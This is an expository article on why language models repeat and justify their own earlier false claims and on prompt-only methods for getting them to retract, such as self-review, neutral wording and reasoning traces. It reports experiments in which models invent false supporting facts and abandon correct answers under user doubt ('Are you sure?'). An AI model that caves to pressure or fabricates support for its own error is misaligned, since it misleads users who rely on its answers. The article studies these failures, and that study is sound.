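# Getting a language model to abandon its own earlier false claims: methods that need no retraining

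## How a model comes to defend its own false claim

A large language model is a program that produces text by prediction. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many questions well, but they also fluently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. A model will reject some of its own false claims when someone presents them in a new conversation, yet repeat them and give reasons for them in the original one. Several methods try to stop this without retraining the model, from asking it to check its answer to deleting the answer from the conversation. Which methods can work depends on why the model keeps repeating the claim.

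### One document, read again at every step

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the context, which the model then uses to produce the next. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it always takes the most likely token, and higher values give the others a better chance.

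A language model receives a chat as a single document. Markers divide the document into turns, and a role label on each turn identifies its source as the user, the model (usually called "assistant"), a tool such as a search engine, or the system, meaning the standing instructions of whoever runs the service. When the user sends a message, the software typically appends it and gives the model the whole document again. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran every model this way in *HalluHard*, a test of 950 multi-turn conversations. The model has only this document and its weights to work from, so it reads its own earlier answer as text, just as it reads the user's question.

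A false claim in the context therefore affects everything the model writes after it. In ordinary writing, people who state that a number is not prime usually go on to give a factor and seldom retract the statement. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised version of the effect. Given a question q, the language model first draws a hypothesis h₀. It then draws each piece of reasoning Rₜ from a probability distribution that depends on q, h₀ and all the earlier pieces. Pieces that agree with h₀ get most of the probability and pieces that contradict it get little, so the reasoning tends to support the first guess. Here, "commitment" means this tendency of an earlier claim to shape later output. Models do sometimes stop and correct themselves.

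Fan and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more frequent in later turns, which they attribute to early errors propagating. Even Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, one of the strongest configurations of early 2026, produced them at a rate of about 30%. This count does not show whether the model would have rejected the same claims elsewhere, a question that an older experiment addressed directly.

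### The snowball experiments

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first set, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime (it always was). In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had). In the third, they listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether any series of them led from one given city to another (none did).

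People tend to answer these questions with yes or no first and give reasons afterwards, and models have learned to do the same. GPT-4 opened with yes or no 95.7% of the time and ChatGPT 98.4%. But finding the right answer takes more sequential steps than the network can carry out while computing a single token. For the questions about primes and flights, results in complexity theory support this for large enough cases, given standard conjectures. So the model guesses, and the guess stays in its response.

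GPT-4 guessed wrong on 83% of questions on average and ChatGPT on 60%. These rates are weak evidence of how hard the questions are, because every question within a set has the same correct answer, so a bias towards the other word is enough to push accuracy far below 50%. The models' explanations matter more than their error rates. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685.

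Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false supporting claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the original conversation. There, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false supporting claims as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. A snowballed hallucination is a false statement that a model makes to support an earlier one but rejects when asked about it separately. Claims that the model failed to reject in the new session do not count. For example, GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth, and it repeated the claim in the new session.

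GPT-4's score on primes (92.5%) calls for some caution, because a tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern. "No" was the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the follow-up. That tendency can't explain the results for flights and senators, where the model had to say yes first and then reject its own evidence. GPT-4 did this for 94% of its flight errors and 74% of its senator errors.

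Raising the temperature barely changed GPT-4's results. At temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9, its error rate was 83.4%, 82.5% and 81.7%, and the share of false support it recognised fell from 87.0% to 84.9%. A higher temperature makes the opening word less predictable, but whichever word the model produces stays in the context. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going at once, might in principle allow the model to settle later on a text with an opening that doesn't commit to an answer. OpenAI's interface did not support beam search, so it went untested.

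Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question had a much larger effect on the error rate:

| Wrong answers | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, direct question | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% |
| ChatGPT, step by step | 27.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, direct question | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The instruction works by having the models write out some reasoning before they give an answer. It did not make them more likely to retract a claim. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and 55 of them contained a claim it rejected in a separate session. The same was true of 123 of ChatGPT's 139 flight errors. In one of these, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when the list had two, and then named a third to match its count.

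Zhang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Sometimes an error survives in a conversation because the model has no better answer, rather than because it is committed to the first one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and it does this poorly for those it has seen only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a model straight after that training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute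 the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, not to writing token by token, since people also utter one word at a time. Clearing the conversation doesn't fix a mistake like this, because the model just produces another date.

A model may instead have the fact and fail to use it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated the two cases by asking three small open models each trivia question six times under a neutral prompt. They attributed a later error to missing knowledge if the right answer had never come up and to unused knowledge if it had come up every time, and they excluded the cases in between. They then added an instruction to be entirely factual despite any problems in the text. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors from unused knowledge, depending on the model and the setting,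 and between 0.8% and 3.2% of the errors from missing knowledge.

Which kind is more common has changed as models have grown. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed to reliably produce between a quarter and a third of the facts. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of those they did not store. Developers make sure their models are trained on Wikipedia, so models will be less likely to have stored obscure or private facts, such as Kalai's birthday.

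A model can fail to retract a false answer even when its weights contain the correct fact. Yang and Jia (2025) studied this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, using three models with seven to eight billion parameters. They collected wrong answers from each model, such as "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City. They kept only the answers that the model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the assistant's turn and let the model continue. The models retracted about a quarter of these answers in the best pairing of model and question set, and 1.5% in the worst.

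Yang and Jia also trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether it was treating an answer as true. The classifier could not reliably tell the model's wrong answers from right ones just after the model gave them, but it did predict which answers the model would take back. When Yang and Jia pushed the internal activity towards "false" at the last token of the answer, the models retracted more than 70% of the time. So these models had no correction ready to suppress, because their internal state registered the wrong answer as correct while they were writing it, whatever they would say in another session.

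The distinction limits every method that works only on the context, because changing the context may release knowledge the model has but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. According to *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024), a model that lacks the answer needs outside knowledge or more training, one with no clear preference for the right answer should probably decline to answer, and only one that has the answer can be steered to it. A model that lacks the answer and is under pressure to change its claim will tend to replace one error with another.

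In practice, researchers test for unused knowledge by asking the question again under other conditions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a fact as accessible if any equivalent phrasing or sampling setting produces the right answer without added hints. The test needs care with snowballed hallucinations, because rejecting the false claim that supports an answer is easier than answering the original question. For example, knowing that 13 does not divide 9677 does not establish whether 9677 is prime.

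### Counting what a method changes

A method that gets a model to revise its answer can have four outcomes: a wrong answer becomes right, a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer, a right answer becomes wrong, or the answer stays the same. Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows only the net change in correct answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that these totals fit anything from no wrong answers corrected and eight right answers made wrong to nine corrected and seventeen made wrong.

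Two rates do better. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the method makes right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If p₀ is the share of right answers beforehand and p₁ the share afterwards, then

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

and the method helps only if c is greater than γ multiplied by p₀/(1 − p₀). That multiplier is 3 when the model starts at 75% and 19 when it starts at 95%. A strong model has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose, so a procedure that improves a weak model can damage a strong one with both rates unchanged.

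Revision can also turn many right answers wrong even when it raises overall accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The revisions corrected 381 wrong answers and raised accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, but they also spoiled 44 of the 230 answers that had been right, or 19%.

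Both rates score an answer only as right or wrong, so they count a model that keeps its error the same as one that replaces it with a new error. These outcomes are very different when the question is whether a method breaks the model's commitment to its earlier claim. Yes/no questions cannot show the difference, since a model that abandons "no" arrives at "yes" whether or not it has learned anything.

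The rates also don't show whether the model admits the mistake. Yang and Jia count an open withdrawal as a success whatever answer follows it. A correction rate instead gives full credit to a silent repair, in which the model gives the right answer without mentioning the earlier one, and no credit to a model that says it was wrong and doesn't know the answer. That admission is the best available result when the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Silent repair also leaves the old claim unmarked in the conversation, where the user and the model can read it again.

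A second attempt will correct some wrong answers by luck. On a question with four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks at random among the other three succeeds a third of the time. The fair comparison for revised answers is clean-slate accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly with no earlier attempt in its context. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran five models ten times each on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Four of them did no measurably better or worse when revising an earlier answer than when answering afresh. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly worse when revising.

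A method that calls the model several times should also be compared with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. When Huang and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT debate mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Planted errors and the model's own

Many experimenters write errors into the context themselves because waiting for a model to err is slow. Injected errors are also easy to study, since their location is known and every model can be given the same ones. Simhi and colleagues placed three false answers to other questions before each test question (helium, for instance, as the element with the symbol H). The models then gave wrong answers to 11–24% of the questions whose answers they demonstrably knew, compared with 4–12% after a plain request for accurate answers.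 This shows that false text in the context makes later answers less accurate, though the models had no claim of their own to defend.

Results from tests with planted errors may not apply to a model's own errors. A model's own mistakes cluster on questions it finds hard, where a fresh attempt may well fail again. An experimenter can plant a mistake on a question the model would otherwise get right, so any method that gets the model to start over will look very effective on planted mistakes. The model's own error was also an answer it rated as likely, whereas it may immediately treat a planted one as implausible. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. If so, tests with simple planted mistakes will overstate the ability to self-correct most in strong models.

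Text from another model can also cause more errors than a model would make by itself. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again with a worked solution by another model, Mistral, in its context. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones. The rates depended on which model wrote the solution and which model had it in context, and neither pair of rates measures how a model treats its own mistakes.

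Yang and Jia's design avoids much of the difficulty because it tests each model on wrong answers that the model itself produced and demonstrably has the knowledge to reject. The design excludes errors that come from missing knowledge, so it can't measure how often a model withdraws those.

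## Asking the model to check its answer

The simplest way to get a model to drop a false claim is to ask it to check its answer. Usually, the model answers a question, criticizes its answer in response to a prompt such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers the question again using that criticism. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model works only from its weights and the conversation.

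The procedure relies on errors being easier to recognise than to avoid. The snowball experiments partly support this, since GPT-4 rejected most of its false supporting claims when shown them in a new session. But in a review, the model checks its answer in the original session, with the answer and all the reasons it gave still in the context.

### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues tried the procedure on four models from 2023 with three sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA asks five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. The other models answered 200 from each of these sets, and the HotpotQA set had 100 questions. Each model reviewed its answer up to twice. In a separate run with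 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the software used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, so these models reviewed only wrong answers.

| Correct answers (%) | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
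| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, everyday questions | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, everyday questions | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, no final score was higher than the initial one. GPT-3.5's score on the everyday questions halved after one review. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which are often related to the question, so a model told to find fault with its choice can easily find reasons to pick another. On mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than the reverse.

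Every score rose with the answer key, but guessing could account for part of the rise. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the everyday questions wrong. A program that guessed a new option at each of two reviews would, on average, correct half of those errors and raise the score to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. Guessing is less likely to explain the mathematics result, because those answers are numbers rather than options on a list. Reitich points out that the key prevents changes to right answers, so GPT-4's rise from 191 to 195 out of 200 means that it corrected exactly four of its nine errors. GPT-4 could therefore correct some of its mistakes, provided that something else stopped it from changing right answers.

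### Why earlier reports were more favourable

Papers on two well-known methods from the same year had reported large gains. One was Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, in which a model writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next one. On HotpotQA, it used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues found a similar gain when they used the correct answers this way, but it disappeared without them.

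In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. On a test that asked for text including a long list of given concepts, this raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues traced the gain to the review instructions, which described the task more fully than the instructions for the first draft. When they reran the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

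Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found that tests of self-correction are often unrealistic or unfair. Unrealistic tests use information that nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key, while unfair tests start from a worse answer than the model could have given with the same information. After setting such tests aside, they found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find that self-correction worked when the task was unusually easy to check, for instance because the response splits into separately checkable parts; when the model got reliable feedback from outside; or when its developers had trained it on a large set of corrections, which is a form of retraining.

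### Finding an error and repairing it

Kamoi and colleagues place the bottleneck in the feedback step, where the model has to work out what is wrong. Tyen and colleagues (2024) separated this step from the repair, and their title gives the result: *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. Zhang draws the lesson that a model able to correct an error once shown where it is may still be unable to find it.

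More recent tests also show that models judge their own answers poorly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measured what share of wrong answers a model sends back for correction and what share of right ones it leaves alone. Each model judged its answer nine times per round. Depending on the rule, it revised the answer if any verdict was negative, if most were, or only if all nine were. Requiring more negative verdicts protected more right answers but let more errors through. Under every rule, the models broke more answers than they fixed as the rounds went on.

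Models can also repair an error without recognising it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* collected 148 wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of 2024. When asked whether each solution was correct, Haiku identified 15 as wrong, but when asked to check and correct them, it got 43 right. It therefore corrected at least 28 solutions that it had failed to reject, probably by working the problem again and reaching a different answer. GPT-3.5, by contrast, flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 45. These detection figures are weak evidence of how well either model can tell right solutions from wrong ones, because the test contained only wrong solutions and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

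In the same experiment, each model named the step where it thought it had gone wrong, then tried again with that hint. The number of corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Haiku. According to the abstract, hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. These results do not contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, who gave their models the true location of the error. A model that names the wrong step adds another false claim to its context.

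### The break-even rule

A review raises accuracy only if its correction rate c is high enough to make up for its corruption rate γ. When a share a of the answers is right to begin with, the break-even rule is:

c/γ > a/(1 − a)

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a = 0.8 and the right-hand side is 4, so checking raises its accuracy only if its correction rate is more than four times its corruption rate. Suppose it corrects 20% of its 200 errors, gaining 40 right answers. If it also spoils 4% of its original 800 right answers, it loses 32 and ends with 808, a net gain of 8. If it spoils 6%, it loses 48 and ends with 792, a net loss of 8.

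If the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ stay constant, each review changes accuracy from a to a(1 − γ) + (1 − a)c. Repeated reviews therefore move accuracy toward c/(c + γ), whatever it was at the start. In the example, that limit is 83.3% with the lower corruption rate and 76.9% with the higher one. Real rates won't stay quite constant, since the errors that survive one review tend to be harder for the model to fix.

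Reliable external feedback brings γ close to zero, because the model leaves its answer alone when a program passes all its tests or a date matches a trusted source. Any correction rate above zero then produces a gain. The answer key had this effect for GPT-4, and the same effect explains why Kamoi and colleagues find that self-correction works well with code interpreters, search engines and proof checkers. Such tools also often identify what is wrong, which is the part of self-correction the model does worst. The benefit depends on accurate feedback, since a faulty test that fails a good program prompts a revision that may break the program.

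Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), applied the rule to newer models on mathematics problems and on yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Under repeated review, o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. A corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not. This low threshold follows from the rule, since a model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects a tenth of its errors can spoil only about one right answer in 190 before its accuracy falls.

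Liu and Meng then gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that put verification first. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. They think that raising the correction rate probably requires training.

### Neutral wording

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the 2023 results. They blame those results on the instruction to "find problems", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. When told to find problems, it replied that snakes also live in other places and changed its answer to a tropical forest. When asked neutrally to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

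Their second condition is a temperature of zero. A review often depends on a single verdict about whether to keep the answer, and a higher temperature makes that verdict more random. GPT-3.5, which tended to give its verdict before its reasons, gained 0.1 points on the everyday questions at temperature zero and lost 1.9 at temperature one. GPT-4-Turbo tended to reason first and was much less sensitive to temperature.

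Under both conditions, all four of the main models improved on average over six sets of questions, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the ability exists. Their appendix includes counts of what happened to individual answers, and these allow a closer test:

| Model, questions and wording | Error kept | Changed to another error | Corrected | Right answers spoiled |
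|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, everyday, "find problems" | 219 | 43 | 32 | 149 of 927 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday, neutral | 265 | 17 | 12 | 11 of 927 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics, "find problems" | 251 | 27 | 17 | 9 of 1,024 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics, neutral | 283 | 8 | 4 | 0 of 1,024 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics, "find problems" | 427 | 224 | 51 | 47 of 617 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics, neutral | 569 | 107 | 26 | 11 of 617 |

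Neutral wording protects right answers mainly because the models then rarely change any answer. GPT-3.5 kept 90% of its errors on the everyday questions and 96% on mathematics. Its net gain on the everyday questions was one answer out of 1,221. In every row of the table, the model replaced more wrong answers with new wrong answers than with right ones, by about four to one for Mistral on mathematics. On these counts, models give up a wrong answer more often under the harsh prompt, but they mostly replace it with another wrong answer.

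GPT-4-Turbo did better. On 200 everyday questions, it corrected seven of its 38 errors, replaced two with other wrong answers and kept all its correct answers, which raised its score from 81% to 84.5%. But its first answers at a temperature of 0.3 scored 86.5%, so the gain from review is smaller than the variation between runs. The mathematics results look just as fragile. Huang and colleagues had also tested this model at temperature zero, with a fairly neutral prompt that asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. After review, it got one fewer question right out of 200, whereas Liu and colleagues report one more.

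Some of the benefit of checking may come from reasoning that the model could have done the first time. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for an answer without an explanation, then had it review that answer, giving its reasons before its verdict. The review raised its score from 75.35% to 75.92%. GPT-3.5 also scored 75.92% without a review when the first prompt asked for an explanation.

Zhang (2026) tested neutral wording more widely, giving 11 open models the same passages and yes/no questions under five review instructions. Accuracy fell on average under all five. The neutral instruction did the least harm, and those that pushed models to change their answers added more new errors than corrections. In a larger comparison, mostly with one instruction per model and task, review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes/no questions and 10 of 28 on mathematics.

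If the model can't judge when to revise, another program might. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using features of the first response such as the model's confidence. On the yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when the classifier decided. On a test of causal reasoning, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B blocked every useful revision, so the model stayed at 56.1%, compared with 83.7% when it revised every answer. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every run kept the classifier's training and test questions separate. The approach also needs questions with known answers, so it still relies on outside information.

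### "Are you sure?"

Chatbot users seldom write careful review instructions and are more likely to express doubt. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such doubt in *Are You Sure?*. In their FlipFlop experiment, a simulated user asked ten models questions from seven tasks, then challenged every answer with one of five phrases, whether the answer was right or wrong, so the challenge gave no information about correctness. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

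Asking "Are you sure?" led the models to change 25% of their right answers and 36% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 8 points. When "I don't think so" came before the question, they changed 54% of their right answers and 69% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 23 points. A false claim of authority, such as a doctorate in linguistics, also led the models to change more answers than the question alone did.

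All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so their changes reflected some knowledge. They still lost accuracy because so many of their first answers were right. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4 began with about 88 right answers in 100 and changed 10% of those, or about nine. It changed 30% of its 12 wrong answers, or between three and four. Even if all the changed wrong answers had become right, it would have ended up with five or six fewer right answers.

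The direction of the changes casts further doubt on how much the models rechecked their answers. When GPT-4 judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, about 95% of its changes went from "inconsistent" to "consistent". When it judged whether arguments were valid, 77% went from "valid" to "invalid". If it were finding its own mistakes, its changes would lean in one direction only if its mistakes did. An apology isn't good evidence that a model has found an error either. GPT-3.5 apologised in 78% of its conversations, although about 71% of its first answers were right.

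A user's doubt makes a model more likely to abandon its earlier claims, including true ones. This can help a user who already knows the answer is wrong, but a user who doesn't know can't tell from the reversal which answer to believe.

### What kind of task

Self-review has worked better on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included one of the clearest examples, Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such a setting can take a very long search, but checking one only requires putting in the values and evaluating the formula. A review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%.

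They also tested BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which call for expert knowledge. Their published counts give these correction and corruption rates, with the correction rate first:

| Correction / corruption (%) | Satisfiability | Extra Hard, open answers | Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 10 / 63 |
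| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / 1 | 22 / 7 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / 1 | 24 / 25 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9 / under 1 | 16 / 27 |

Accuracy rose in all fifteen cases, but the models behaved very differently across tasks. On satisfiability, they recognised their right answers and kept them. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers, yet its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so few right answers to begin with. Random guessing would score 11% on questions with nine options, so Haiku was probably replacing one guess with another.

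Within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, gains were larger on tasks that two other models had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). When a task has no clear standard of correctness, a model can end up revising almost every answer. In the word game Codenames, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a fresh attempt or a majority vote, so part of the gain on the harder reasoning tasks may come from trying twice. This is less of a concern for satisfiability, because fresh attempts alone would not explain corruption rates near zero.

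The effect of asking a model to check its answer also depends on the answer's format. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models answer the same questions in their own words and as multiple choice, with up to five rounds of revision. When answering in their own words, the models corrected many errors in the first round or two, then increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones as they drifted from the question. When choosing from fixed options, they rarely changed their answers in either direction and usually kept a wrong first choice through all five rounds. This stability is probably due partly to the milder prompts that Rahmani and colleagues used, since GPT-3.5 had switched freely between fixed options when Huang and colleagues told it to find problems.

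### Whether stronger models' errors resist correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors. It proposes that they no longer slip in arithmetic and mostly go wrong by misunderstanding the problem, which a second look is less likely to fix. The hypothesis rests on a comparison of three models. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, solved 94% of the problems and corrected 17% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 27% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29%.

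The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors by type, and nobody checked the classification.

Other results are mixed. Gemini Pro had the lowest correction rate of its group on the open-answer questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard and the highest on satisfiability problems. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a mid-sized programming model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, repaired the largest share of its own faulty code, at 12.6%, while the largest and smallest models tested repaired less. Users in that test asked for changes that should not have altered the code's behaviour, so any repair was a side effect.

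Liu and colleagues report that larger models correct themselves better. On the mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 gained 14 points from a neutral review, while the 3-billion version gained 0.3. But the larger model's first answers had scored only 74.5%, against 85.2% for the smaller one. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at school mathematics, so the scoring software may have failed to read some of its first answers. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that when software fails to extract a final answer from a model's first response but succeeds on the second, the result looks the same as a genuine correction. Test conditions can change scores greatly. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 83.6% on this set of problems in Liu and colleagues' experiment and at 21.7% in Zhang's.

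A strong model can do badly when asked to check its answers, even if its errors are no harder to correct than other models' errors. At 94% accuracy, the break-even ratio is about 16, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by that much. With DeepSeek's 17% correction rate, spoiling just over 1% of its right answers would cancel the gain.

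## Longer reasoning around a first answer

A review starts after the model has answered, but a reasoning model can do much of the same checking and revising beforehand. Its developers train it to write out its reasoning at length, in what is called a trace, before giving a final answer. They usually do this by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can mark, or by training a smaller model on a larger one's traces. In a trace, the model can delay giving an answer, propose a candidate, check it and go back to try something else, often with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check".

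Longer reasoning could help in two ways. A model that works through the problem first may avoid the false answer altogether, or it may reach that answer and take it back before replying. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

Reasoning models have become better at finding mistakes in solutions supplied by someone else. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reran the test by Tyen and colleagues in which a model must locate the first wrong step. Depending on the task, GPT-4 located 17–62% of the errors and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located 64–92%. A model may find it harder to locate a mistake in its own trace once it has built on that mistake.

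### After the first candidate

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each produced 3,427 traces on problems from five mathematics sets. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then recorded every line in each trace that stated an answer to the question or left only a trivial step, such as taking a remainder, to reach one. It did not have to solve the problem or judge the answer. People checked 426 of the recorded lines and accepted 94%.

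Kang and colleagues call the text between two candidate answers a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. In the remaining reflections, the model replaces a wrong answer with a different wrong one, or a right answer with a wrong one. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases fewer than 2% were corrective.

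These shares make reflection look less useful than it is, because most first candidates were right and left nothing to correct. Between the first candidate and the final answer, average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. That is a net removal of 7–19% of the errors. The gains were proportionally larger on MATH-500, which strong models find easy, than on AIME 2025, a competition for talented school students:

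| Correct (%) | MATH-500, first candidate | MATH-500, final answer | AIME 2025, first candidate | AIME 2025, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 93.1 | 96.2 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 90.8 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.4 | 89.0 | 33.1 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 92.3 | 94.9 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9 | 93.9 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
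| Magistral Small | 94.0 | 97.0 | 70.4 | 72.9 |
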